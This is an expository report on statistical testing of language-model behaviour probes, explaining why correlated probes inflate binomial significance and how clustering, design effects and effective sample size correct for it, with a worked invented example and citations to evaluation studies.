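# Significance tests for language-model behaviour when evaluation probes are correlated: the domain-block bootstrap and effective sample size

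## Probes, binomial tests and the assumption of independence

Researchers usually study how a language model behaves by asking it many short questions, called probes. They decide beforehand which answers show the behaviour, such as agreeing with a mistaken user or picking the riskier of two options, and count those answers. They then use a significance test to judge whether the count is further from a reference value than chance would explain. For answers scored yes or no, the standard choice is the binomial test.

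The binomial test is valid only when the answers are independent, but questions that share a subject or sentence pattern often get the same answer for the same reason. The remedies come largely from survey statistics and the social sciences. An analyst can replace the number of questions with a smaller "effective sample size", or treat each group of related questions as the unit of analysis.

### How researchers produce probes

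In this report, a probe is a single test prompt, and a rule scores the model's answer as showing the behaviour or not. (The word can also mean a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations.) Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,200 probes for *Your LLM, Your Style* to measure something like personality. The probes cover 20 behaviour patterns, including organisation, financial risk-taking and modesty. Each describes a situation with two sensible ways to act, and the score records which one the model chooses. Some probes ask what the model itself would do, some ask it for advice, and some give it a task.

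People rarely write thousands of unrelated questions by hand. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 47.5% used synthetic examples to increase their size. There are a few standard ways to produce many probes from a small amount of written material, and each makes the probes resemble one another in a different way.

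One way to produce many probes is to combine a list of domains with a few templates. A domain is a subject area that covers several probes, such as medicine or finance, and a template is a fixed wording with slots to fill. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a study of how a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, uses four domains of 30 entities each and six yes/no templates per domain, which gives 720 different questions. In the food domain, the templates include "Is x healthy?" and "Would you call x a fruit?", where x is a food such as tomato or kale.

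Evaluators can also create more probes by paraphrasing existing ones. *Please Reach Out* (2026), which examines whether models direct people to professional help after they disclose mental-health problems, rewords each item of two standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety five times. The easiest method is to repeat the same question, since most models generate text partly at random and may answer differently the second time. *The One-Word Census* (2026) gives each model 96 prompts, such as "Name a color", eight times each, which yields 768 answers per model to 96 questions.

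A cluster is any group of probes whose answers may be correlated. It can be a domain, a template, a set of paraphrases or the repeated samples of one prompt. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives examples from well-known benchmarks, such as several questions about one reading passage or one mathematics problem translated into many languages. Answers can be correlated because the probes share a topic or wording. A model that has learned to be cautious about medicine will be cautious on most medical probes, and a leading phrase in a template will push the answers to every probe that contains it in the same direction.

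### From a count to a p-value

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues, which covers papers up to 2024, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Researchers who do test a count start with a null hypothesis, a precise statement of what they would expect if there were no effect. For a choice between two options, the null hypothesis is often that the model picks each half the time. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), for example, tests whether the share of answers in which a model declines to commit to yes or no differs from a reference rate of 0.5. The test is two-sided, so a share well below 0.5 counts against the null hypothesis as much as one well above it.

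Suppose there are n probes and the null hypothesis gives each of them the probability q of showing the behaviour. The probability that exactly k of them show it is then

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n probes those are. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a count at least as extreme as the one the researchers saw. For a one-sided test of an observed count s, they add up the formula for k = s, s + 1 and so on up to n. For a two-sided test with q = ½ the distribution is symmetric, and they double the smaller tail. No approximation enters at any step, hence the name "exact binomial test".

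Researchers fix a significance level in advance, commonly 0.05, and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. In *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), a study of language understanding in Cameroon Pidgin English and Camfranglais, for example, each model makes 114 predictions, and guessing would be right a third of the time. The one-sided p-value is 0.047 for 47 correct predictions and 0.070 for 46, so 47 is the lowest score that is significant at the 0.05 level.

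The size of a test is how often it rejects a null hypothesis that is true. With the same figures, a model that only guessed would score 47 or more in 4.7% of runs, so the size is 4.7%. It is slightly below 5% because scores are whole numbers, so the cutoff can't be adjusted to give exactly 5%. A test is valid if its size does not exceed the stated level. Power is how often the test detects an effect of a given magnitude. With 200 independent probes and a null rate of 50%, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects when the count is 115 or more, or 85 or fewer. Its size is about 4%. If the model's true rate were 60%, the test would detect the difference about 79% of the time.

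All of these numbers depend on two assumptions. The first is that the trials are independent, meaning that once the rate is known, the answer to one probe carries no information about the answer to another. Multiplying q by itself k times is valid only under this assumption. The second is that every probe has the same chance of showing the behaviour, since the formula uses a single q. A UMass (2018) lecture on testing in language processing lists binomial tests among the techniques to apply after assuming that the units are independent draws from one distribution.

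Unequal rates do not by themselves make the binomial test invalid. If 200 probes have different fixed rates that average 50%, and the answers are otherwise independent, the total varies slightly less than the binomial formula predicts, so the test is slightly conservative. The test becomes unreliable when results on different probes tend to rise and fall together. For example, a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt might show the behaviour on 14 of 20 probes, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.12. If every question is asked ten times, the count becomes 140 of 200 and the p-value drops below one in a million, although the repeats add no information about the model.

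### What researchers do about it

Few researchers would treat identical answers as independent observations, but milder forms of this mistake are common enough to appear in lists of errors. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a methodological framework for psychological research on language models, warns against analysing 1,000 completions from one model under the same or similar prompts as if they were 1,000 independent participants. Some recent studies deliberately avoid this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimates certain rates from 670 generated answers each, but computes the uncertainty as if there were 52 observations, the number of prompts. *Please Reach Out* averages its paraphrases and other variants into 42 symptom groups before testing anything, and describes this as conservative because it amounts to assuming perfect correlation within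 each group.

Writing every scenario separately also helps, because it removes shared wording, but it does not prevent a shared reaction to instructions that all the scenarios have in common. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents respect limits on what they may do, compares two conditions on 45 scenarios with McNemar's test, which is a binomial test on the scenarios where the two conditions give different outcomes. The paper treats the tests as valid because the scenarios have different callers, tools and requests, and the model meets each in a fresh session. If a model picked up a general habit of refusing from the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every scenario), its outcomes would be correlated, and the paper names this as the main risk.

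Generating probes from templates makes the gap between the number written and the number counted much wider. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, asked whether language models share human illusions about time. Each of their probes is a pair of short stories about events of equal length, and the model chooses the one that felt longer. In one pair, Andrew notices a flickering reflection in a puddle, first while casually checking his email and then while working on an urgent project. Software filled the slots in such stories from lists of names, activities and events, another language model paraphrased the results, and a length filter removed about a third. That left 6,684 pairs from 115 templates, or about 58 pairs per template. Andrew's pair is one of 629 of the same type, and the low-stakes and high-stakes activities in all of them came from a list of only five entries.

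Bao and Srikumar point out that pairs from one template are not statistically independent, so they cluster the standard errors by template when they evaluate models on these pairs. A standard error measures how much an average would typically vary from one sample to the next. A clustered standard error is calculated from the totals of whole clusters, so it allows for any degree of agreement within a template. For illusions with few templates, they add an adjustment based on Student's t distribution, which widens the margin of error when there are few clusters. The correction can hardly change the conclusion for the strongest illusions, since nearly all of the 14 models chose the predicted story between 85% and 100% of the time. It matters for weak effects, such as the type that includes Andrew's pair, where results stayed near chance. Treating the 629 answers for that type as independent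 could easily have made a quirk of five activities look like a real effect.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) openly takes the other approach. It studies how language models assign responsibility and blame. In one experiment, the researchers altered a model's internal activations along a direction associated with a concept such as intention, then checked whether the model's judgement of a person in a story shifted as psychological theory predicts. A question counts as a success only if the judgement shifts in the predicted direction for every change they tried; a tie is a failure. They then use the one-sided exact binomial test given above, with q = ½, to test whether more than half of the questions succeed. A setting passes if p is below 0.01 in each of three comparisons: with the unaltered model, with a random direction, and with a direction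 learned from shuffled labels.

Many of the questions are related, however. Many of the stories involve two or three people, and each person is the subject of a separate question about the same event. The more controlled part of the benchmark is based on 11 templates. Yu and colleagues state that the binomial model assumes independent questions and that their p-values "do not account for dependence among questions derived from the same scenario". They do account for this dependence when analysing the accuracy of models' judgements, by resampling whole groups of questions. At the layer depth with the broadest support, 33 of 50 settings passed the binomial tests. We cannot tell how many would still pass after a correction, because a list of passes and failures does not distinguish a p-value of 0.009 from one of a billionth. The requirement to pass three comparisons offers limited reassurance,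 as all three use the same questions and would share the same dependence.

### A data set to work with

The same invented example, small enough to check by hand, illustrates each method. A researcher writes 200 yes/no probes, 20 in each of 10 domains, and gives each probe to a model once. "Yes" means the answer shows the behaviour, and the null hypothesis is a "yes" rate of 50%. The domains appear here in order of their "yes" counts.

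| Domain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, out of 20 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 124 |
| Share | 95% | 85% | 80% | 70% | 65% | 60% | 55% | 45% | 40% | 25% | 62% |

The total is 124 of 200, or 62%. Under the null hypothesis the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the result is almost three and a half standard deviations above the expected count. The two-sided binomial p-value is about 0.0009. By the usual conventions that is strong evidence, and a paper could report that the model shows the behaviour more often than not (p < 0.001).

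The domain counts fit poorly with the formula behind that p-value. If all 200 probes were independent and shared a rate of 62%, the counts in groups of 20 would scatter around 12.4 with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The actual standard deviation is 4.3, about twice as large. A count as high as 19 would occur in fewer than one domain in a thousand, as would a count as low as 5, yet both occur among these ten. The model seems to have a different tendency in each domain. If each domain is treated as one observation, the clear majority among 200 probes becomes seven domains above one half and three below. How much the differences between domains should weaken the evidence depends on how strongly answers within a domain are correlated, and on whether the claim concerns these ten subjects or subjects in general.

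## What the p-value is about, and which probes belong together

The binomial test gives the invented data a p-value of 0.0009, but seven domains above one half and three below look like much weaker evidence. The case for correcting the test has four steps. First, the researcher is making a claim about the model's behaviour in general, not only on the 200 probes. Second, the ten domains stand for others the researcher could have chosen. Third, answers within a domain share causes. Fourth, the 200 answers are therefore not 200 independent pieces of evidence for the claim. Each step is open to objection, and the objections matter in practice because they lead to different standard errors.

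### Claims that reach beyond the probes

A significance test is useful when researchers want to generalize from the answers they collected to something larger, such as other samples from the model, other wordings or other questions. Most papers make claims of this kind, such as "the model prefers the riskier option", which isn't limited to the prompts tested. But if a researcher cares only about 200 particular prompts, and the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, then the "yes" rate on those prompts is exactly 62% and there is no uncertainty to measure.

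Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, found that results can depend heavily on details that a broad claim about counting leaves out. They asked GPT-4 how often a word appears in a list, using 500 random lists for each version of the task. With lists of 20 items, each either "mango" or "peach", its accuracy was 48.2%, and the usual margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points. Accuracy rose to 76.2% when they put the list before the question instead of after it, and fell to 29.6% when they kept the original wording but changed the items to "airedale" and "aspidistra". The margin of error covers only the random choice of lists, so it is a lower bound for any broader claim about counting. GPT-4 is an old model, but the same statistical problem applies to newer ones.

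A researcher can avoid this problem by claiming less. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums of money. They ran each model 30 times per condition and treated each run as a participant. They say that their p-values support conclusions about one model configuration under their own prompts, and that broader conclusions depend on replication. Their results support this caution. Kimi K2.5 rated gains as more intense than equal losses when each sum came in a separate prompt, but rated losses as more intense when all the sums came in one prompt. Both differences had p-values below 0.001.

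### Three null hypotheses for the same data

For the invented data, "no effect" could mean at least three things, each with its own standard error.

| Null hypothesis | What would change if someone repeated the study | Standard error | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer is an independent flip of a fair coin | The flips | 0.035 | 0.0009 |
| The "yes" rate averages 50% over these ten domains | The probes and answers within each domain | 0.031 | 0.0001 |
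| The "yes" rate averages 50% over all the domains that these ten stand for | The domains too | 0.068 | 0.11 |

If every answer is a coin flip, the binomial test is exact whatever the domains are, because the model has no tendency in any of them. But rejecting this hypothesis doesn't show that the model has an overall preference for "yes" or "no". For example, a model might say "yes" to everything in half of all domains and "no" to everything in the other half. Suppose a researcher draws ten domains at random and writes 20 probes for each. Exactly 100 of the 200 answers are "yes" only if the domains split five and five, which happens about 25% of the time. Every other split gives at least 120 or at most 80, so the binomial test rejects about 75% of the time. Those rejections are correct, since the answers are not coin flips, but a paper that reported a general preference for "yes" would be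 wrong.

Some researchers care about exactly the ten domains they tested, perhaps because a product covers only those. Survey statisticians call such groups fixed strata: together they make up the whole population, and every sample includes all of them. If p_c is the share of "yes" answers in domain c, the standard error of the average is

SE = (1/10) × √(Σ p_c(1 − p_c)/20)

The products p_c(1 − p_c) range from 0.0475 in the first domain to 0.2475 in the seventh and eighth, and sum to 1.935. The standard error is 0.031, so 62% is 3.9 standard errors above one half, and p is about 0.0001. This is stronger evidence than the binomial test gives, because differences between domains no longer count as noise. The calculation assumes that the 20 probes in a domain are independent draws from all the probes someone could write for it.

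If the ten domains are a sample from a larger set, a repeat of the study would use different ones, so differences between domains add to the uncertainty. The simplest approach is to treat each domain's share as one observation. The ten shares have a standard deviation of 0.216, and dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 0.068, about twice the binomial figure. The result is now 1.75 standard errors above one half, and Student's t distribution with nine degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.11. The p-values of 0.0001 and 0.11 are compatible because the data are strong evidence about these ten domains but weak evidence about domains in general.

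### Clark's fallacy and the replies to it

Psychologists who study language have argued about this problem for half a century, usually citing Herbert H. Clark (1973), *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. As Ball and colleagues retell it, Clark used a thought experiment from an earlier author, Coleman. Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of participants and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results would hold up with new participants and the same words, but neither supports a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, because the experimenters allowed for variation between participants and ignored variation between words. Likewise, an evaluator who samples many answers to the same few prompts learns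 little about how the results would vary with other prompts.

Clark wanted tests that generalise to new people and new words at once. Psychologists were used to calculating a test statistic called F₁, which averages over words and compares participants. A second statistic, F₂, averages over participants and compares words. Clark's solution in its simplest form combines them:

min F′ = F₁ × F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

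Min F′ is always smaller than both F₁ and F₂, so it is harder to reach significance with it. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, checked these tests on simulated experiments. In extreme cases, F₁ and F₂ gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should. But min F′ was very conservative when words differed little from one another, which makes it more likely to miss real effects in that case.

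One reply to Clark is that experimenters do not pick words at random. They match nouns and verbs for length and frequency, or use the same words in every condition, so most of the differences between words cancel out. The argument went on for decades, and Raaijmakers (2003), in *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, still found much confusion about how to analyse such experiments.

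Matching helps when the claim is a comparison. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends analysing the difference on each item when two language models answer the same items. Matching doesn't help with a claim that the "yes" rate is above 50%, because there is no second condition to cancel out the domain differences. Even in a matched comparison, the difference between two models may vary between domains.

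Another reply is that the materials are sometimes the whole population. An experiment on the names of the months can include all twelve, and Clark's argument then does not apply. Most language-model studies, however, test only a sample. GSM-Symbolic, for example, took 100 school mathematics problems from a set of about 8,500, turned each into a template, and generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. It reported that 25 models did worse on the variants than on the originals, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. That conclusion is about reasoning, so the 100 problems are a sample of a larger population.

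Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models using a regression that gives each template its own difficulty, and resampled whole templates to calculate p-values. Only eight models showed a significant change. The other 12 may still have got worse, but by too little to detect with 100 templates.

### When correlation calls for a correction

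The invented counts vary more across domains than a single "yes" rate would explain (chi-squared test, p < 0.0001), so answers within a domain clearly have something in common. This alone doesn't settle whether the standard error needs correcting for correlation.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, show that this does not follow. They write about economics, where researchers routinely cluster standard errors by state or county, and argue that the decision to cluster depends on how the data came about. If a researcher draws units at random from the whole population, the ordinary standard error is correct however much members of a group resemble each other, and clustering makes it too large. This applies to an evaluator who draws 200 prompts at random from a log of user requests and then sorts them by subject. The model may treat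 all the medical prompts alike, but the sample contains roughly the right proportion of them. An evaluator who first picks ten subjects and then writes 20 probes for each has left out every other subject.

In a draft of the same paper, Abadie and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with a simulation. They created a population of ten million units in 100 clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by one in half of the clusters and lowered it by one in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They drew a random 1% of the units 10,000 times and calculated 95% confidence intervals. The intervals contained the true value 95% of the time with ordinary standard errors, which averaged 0.007, and every time with clustered standard errors, which averaged 0.051. The clustered intervals were therefore much wider than necessary. But if the 100 clusters had been drawn at random from 1,000, the clustered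 standard errors would have been correct and the ordinary ones far too small. A researcher could not tell from the sample alone which case applied.

Clustering is also necessary when an evaluator assigns a treatment to whole clusters. Suppose the evaluator compares two system prompts by using one for all the medical probes and the other for all the financial ones. Any difference between medicine and finance would then look like an effect of the system prompt, even if the evaluator cared only about those two subjects.

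Nor do researchers have to choose between full correction and none. Abadie and colleagues used census data on 2.6 million people to estimate how earnings differ between those who attended college and those who did not. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012, and clustering by state raised it to 0.0269. The data include every state, so the clustered figure allows for unseen states that do not exist. Their own estimator, which takes this into account, gave 0.0035. When the sample contains a fraction f of all the clusters, they combine two variances:

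V = f × V_fixed + (1 − f) × V_sampled

V_fixed is the variance if the sample includes every cluster, and V_sampled is the variance if it includes only a tiny fraction of them. Survey statisticians use the same weighting for a simple average, so it applies to the invented data. If the ten domains were a random half of a list of 20, the standard error would be 0.053 and the result would be 2.3 standard errors above one half, which is borderline significant.

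We can conclude that probes are not independent draws only if answers within a domain share causes and the sampled domains represent others outside the sample. We can check only the first condition in the data.

### Domains that nobody sampled

The argument's weak point is that hardly anyone samples domains. In a typical evaluation, someone lists medicine, finance, law and other subjects until the list seems long enough. There is no complete list of subjects to draw from, so strictly speaking the sampling theory behind the standard error of 0.068 does not apply.

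One response is to treat hand-picked domains as fixed and report 0.031. This is reasonable if the paper limits its claims to those domains, but most papers don't. The lack of a random sample makes a general claim harder to justify, not more precise. If the researcher would have accepted ten other domains as a test of the same claim, the choice of domains could have affected the result, and 0.031 doesn't account for that. But if a company's usage policy has ten categories and an evaluator wants to know how well a model follows that policy, those ten are the whole population, and no others could replace them.

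For a general claim, 0.068 is the better figure, but it relies on the chosen domains being typical of the rest, and hand-picked domains may not be. A researcher who picks domains where the behaviour has already turned up will get an average that is too high, and the standard error won't account for that bias. Picking domains to be as different as possible may exaggerate the variation between them and make the standard error too large, while picking similar ones, such as cardiology, oncology and paediatrics, makes it too small. The figure is therefore a rough guide to how much the result depends on the choice of domains, judging by the ones the researcher tried. It is still more believable than assuming that the choice doesn't matter, because the "yes" rate ranges from 25% to 95% across the ten domains.

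Researchers can also report both standard errors in one sentence, so readers can use whichever fits their question. For example, they could write, "The model answered yes to 62% of probes in these ten domains; the standard error is 3 points for these domains and about 7 points for domains in general."

### Which level to cluster at

An answer can belong to several clusters. It may be one of eight samples of a paraphrase, which is one of five paraphrases of a template, which is one of several templates for a domain. When clusters are nested, the researcher only has to choose the highest level whose units are a sample from a larger population. A standard error based on domain totals includes the effects of templates, paraphrases and random sampling of answers, which all make the totals vary. If the domains are fixed but the templates could have been different, the template is the right cluster.

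Stopping at too low a level repeats Clark's fallacy. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes the most basic version, in which a researcher takes one answer as typical of a prompt and mistakes random variation for an effect of wording. The study therefore samples each prompt repeatedly and separates the variation due to prompts, models and chance. Repeated sampling solves only this part of the problem. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* points out that correlation between repeated runs reflects the randomness of a model's responses to a prompt. It does not show how much the result would change with a different template or domain.

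Economists have often advised choosing the largest clusters available, to be safe. Abadie and colleagues object that this can make standard errors too large even in big samples. Large clusters also reduce power, because there are fewer of them.

The choice of group is less obvious when groups cut across each other. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models protect users from housing scams. They wrote 20 scenario families, each based on one rental property. Every family has five versions, one honest and four with different kinds of fraud, and each version comes in three styles, from openly suspicious to reassuring. The resulting 300 conversations could be grouped by family, fraud or style. They grouped them by family because the 15 conversations in each family share a setting. This also makes sense on sampling grounds, because the study compares the kinds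 of fraud and the styles, while the 20 properties represent a wider set of properties.

The effect of this choice varied by model. Llama 3.1 8B stepped in to protect the user in 24.2% of the 240 scam conversations. Treating these as independent would give a 95% interval of about 19% to 30%, while resampling whole families gave 13% to 37%. GPT-4.1-mini stepped in half the time, and resampling families gave an interval of 44.6% to 55.4%, slightly narrower than the 43.7% to 56.3% for independent conversations. This interval is probably narrower because every family contains the same mix of frauds and styles. If a model reacts mainly to the kind of fraud, the family totals will be more alike than if its answers were independent.

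Sometimes both groupings stand for something larger. Suppose the 200 invented probes came from four templates, each used five times in every domain. A leading phrase in one template would affect answers in all ten domains, and clustering by domain would miss this. Two-way clustering allows for both:

V = V_domain + V_template − V_both

V_domain is the variance calculated from domain totals, V_template from template totals, and V_both from the totals for each combination of domain and template. Pairs of probes that share both a domain and a template are counted in both V_domain and V_template, so subtracting V_both removes the double counting.

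The number of templates now limits precision. If "yes" rates vary across templates in general with a standard deviation of 8 points, using only four templates contributes a standard error of 4 points to the average. Combined with the 6.8 points from the domains, this gives a total standard error of 7.9 points. Adding domains would not reduce the templates' contribution. Four templates are also too few to estimate the variation between templates well, and in small samples the formula can produce a negative variance estimate.

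The main alternative is a mixed model, a regression that estimates a separate shift for each member of each grouping. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* gives a short example for sessions crossed with items. It also says that the model should usually allow the effect of an experimental condition to differ between sessions or items.

### Clusters inferred from the text of the prompts

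Many benchmarks have no labels for domain or template. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, 2026) infer clusters from the wording. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then calculate the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for points scattered at random and near 1 for tight clusters. It was between 0.61 and 0.90 for 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. This is weak evidence of a problem, because the statistic compares the prompts with points spread evenly through the space, and few collections of real sentences would be spread that way. Similar prompts also may not get similar answers.

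Their statistical model does use the answers. It is Bayesian, and for n prompts its prior puts the number of clusters at around n/2. Given a number S, an algorithm groups the most similar embeddings until there are S clusters. All prompts in cluster k share one success rate p_k, which has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The number of successes in m runs of a prompt follows a binomial distribution with that rate. The overall score is the average of the cluster rates, (p₁ + … + p_S)/S. The calculation repeats this for 10,000 values of S and gives more weight to groupings that fit the answers well. Because clusters count equally in this average, ten near-copies of a prompt count about as much as one prompt on its own. The correction therefore changes the score as well as its uncertainty.

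Llewellyn and colleagues tried this on four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that scans language models for security weaknesses. They ran each set 25 times on each of two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. Based on the number of clusters the method found, treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At those rates, a set of 56 prompts would be equivalent to between 10 and 43 independent prompts.

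Using the clusters also reduced errors in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4% to 73%. This is good evidence that similar prompts succeed or fail together, but not about new kinds of attack, because the researchers split the data so that each held-out prompt closely resembled some of the rest.

The correction could change a comparison between models. One set of attacks tries to make a model print control codes that can disrupt other software. The simple success rates were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia, but the corrected rates were 26% and 24%, so Mamba no longer looked clearly more vulnerable.

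The intervals also became narrower, although a method that finds fewer independent samples might be expected to widen them. Mamba's went from 22–40% to 24–28%, and with sentence embeddings the intervals narrowed for all eight combinations of model and attack set. They narrowed because the method treats the clusters as fixed strata. Its interval covers uncertainty about the success rate in each cluster and about how many clusters there are, but not the possibility that the benchmark could have contained other kinds of attack. A security team that wants to know about attacks outside the benchmark would need to include the variation between clusters, which would make the intervals wider.

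## How correlation within domains inflates variance and false positives

If the ten invented domains are meant to represent other domains too, the binomial test understates the uncertainty. The size of the error depends on how many probes each domain contains and how strongly the scores of probes in the same domain are correlated.

### Two definitions of the intracluster correlation

The intracluster correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between the scores of two different probes from the same domain. Score each answer 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let p be the overall "yes" rate. Each score then has variance p(1 − p), and the probability that two probes from one domain both get a "yes" is

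P(both yes) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

The probability that two probes from the same domain both show the behaviour rises from p² when ρ = 0, as for independent events, to p when ρ = 1, because the second answer then always matches the first. Moderate correlation is hard to notice when reading transcripts. If p = ½ and ρ = 0.15, the two probes get the same answer 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the probes were independent.

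Many authors define ρ as a share of variance instead, among them Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. Suppose each domain has its own "yes" rate π, these rates average p, and answers within a domain are independent once π is known. The variance of a single score then splits into a part between domains and a part within them:

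p(1 − p) = Var(π) + E[π(1 − π)]

Two probes from the same domain have only π in common, so the covariance of their scores is Var(π). Dividing by the variance of a score gives

ρ = Var(π) / (p(1 − p))

which is both the correlation and the share of variance that lies between domains. This version makes ρ easier to picture. When p = ½, a ρ of 0.01 means that domain rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A ρ of 0.05 corresponds to 11 points, 0.15 to 19 points and 0.30 to 27 points.

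### The variance of an average

Suppose there are n probes in domains of m probes each. The variance of the total score is the sum of the n variances, plus the covariance of every ordered pair of different probes. Each probe has m − 1 partners in its own domain, so there are n(m − 1) pairs within domains, each with covariance ρp(1 − p). Pairs from different domains have covariance zero. Therefore

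Var(total) = n × p(1 − p) + n(m − 1) × ρp(1 − p)

The average is the total divided by n, so its variance is this expression divided by n²:

Var(average) = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that the binomial test uses, and the factor in brackets is the design effect. With 200 probes in domains of 20, the total variance includes 200 individual variances and the covariances of 3,800 ordered pairs within domains. If ρ is 0.15, the pairs add as much as another 570 variances would, so the total is 3.85 times what the binomial formula gives. The increase is large even though each correlation is weak, because each probe is correlated with 19 others.

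The statistician Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965, according to *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* (Kalton, Brick and Lê), a chapter of a United Nations handbook on household surveys. The design effect is generally the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling design divided by its variance in a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of probes by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

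Kish proposed his formula on intuitive grounds. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri later derived it from a model in *A model based justification of Kish’s formula for design effects* (1999). The model assumes that all scores have the same variance, that every pair of scores within a cluster has the same correlation, and that scores from different clusters are uncorrelated. If the same few templates appear in every domain, the last assumption fails and the formula's correction is too small.

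Published values of ρ for language models vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models that cite web sources name individual people, reports a ρ of 0.258 among about 20 answers to the same prompt. The design effect is 5.9, so 2,400 answers are equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule. Across 30 models, ρ ranges from 0.87 to 0.91, which gives a design effect of about 40.

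Repeated samples of one prompt can be even more alike. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, runs each of its 225 short scenarios 30 times at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. The repeats hardly ever differ, so ρ is close to 1 and the design effect is close to 30. Treating all 6,750 answers as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of about √30, or 5.5.

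### From the design effect to false positives

The binomial test rejects at the 5% level when the average is more than about 1.96 binomial standard errors from the null value. The true standard error is larger by the square root of the design effect, so the cutoff is only 1.96/√(design effect) true standard errors away. If the average is roughly normally distributed, the test rejects a true null hypothesis with probability

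False-positive rate = 2 × (1 − Φ(1.96/√(design effect)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The null hypothesis here is that the "yes" rate averages 50% over domains in general. A design effect of 1 gives the intended 5%.

| ρ | 20 probes per domain | 100 probes per domain | 1,000 probes per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% | 6% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 16% | 55% |
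| 0.05 | 16% | 42% | 78% |
| 0.15 | 32% | 62% | 87% |
| 0.30 | 45% | 72% | 91% |

With 20 probes per domain and a ρ of 0.15, nearly one in three tests of a true null hypothesis would be significant at the 5% level. The number of domains does not appear in the formula, so doubling it makes the average more precise, but the binomial test still understates the uncertainty by the same factor and gives false positives just as often.

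These rates are approximate, especially when domains are few and correlations are strong. In the earlier example of a model that answers "yes" to everything in half of all domains and "no" in the rest, ρ is 1 and the formula gives 66%. The exact rate with ten domains is about 75%, because the number of "yes" answers can only change in steps of 20.

Simulations show that the formula works well in milder cases. Anglin simulated a text classifier whose accuracy differed from one author to another, with a ρ of about 0.1 and an average of three texts per author. Confidence intervals computed as if every text were independent missed the true accuracy about 8% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The formula predicts between 7% and 8%.

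Stronger clustering produces more false positives. In *Consequences of ignoring clustering in linear regression*, the false-positive rate for regressions with a continuous explanatory variable rose from about 5% to about 70% as ρ rose from near zero to about 0.30.

### Small correlations in large domains

A ρ of 0.01 has little effect when domains are small, but the effect grows with domain size. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a paper on medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment, calculates how much larger the standard error should be. It should be 1.04 times the usual figure with 10 observations per cluster, 1.41 times with 100, and 3.31 times with 1,000.

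Adding probes to each domain reduces the error from sampling probes but not the error from sampling domains. Suppose ten domains have "yes" rates with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is a ρ of 0.01 when p = ½. The choice of domains alone gives the average a standard error of 5/√10, or about 1.6 points, and the true standard error can't fall below that however many probes each domain contains. With 1,000 probes per domain, the binomial standard error is only 0.5 points, and more probes would shrink it further.

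Benchmarks often have large subject categories. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) analyzes MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. It compares adjacent models in the ranking by the difference between their scores on each question. The median ρ for these differences was only 0.001, but that was enough for a design effect of 1.88. For the fourth- and fifth-ranked models, ρ was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5, because the gap between them came mostly from particular subjects.

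In matched comparisons such as these, difficulty that the models share cancels out. *Who Gets Named* gave every model the same prompts, so it does not apply its design effect to comparisons between models, where it would correct in the wrong direction. The relevant ρ is the one for the differences between models. This ρ may be close to zero or, as with Kotawala's fourth and fifth models, large enough to matter.

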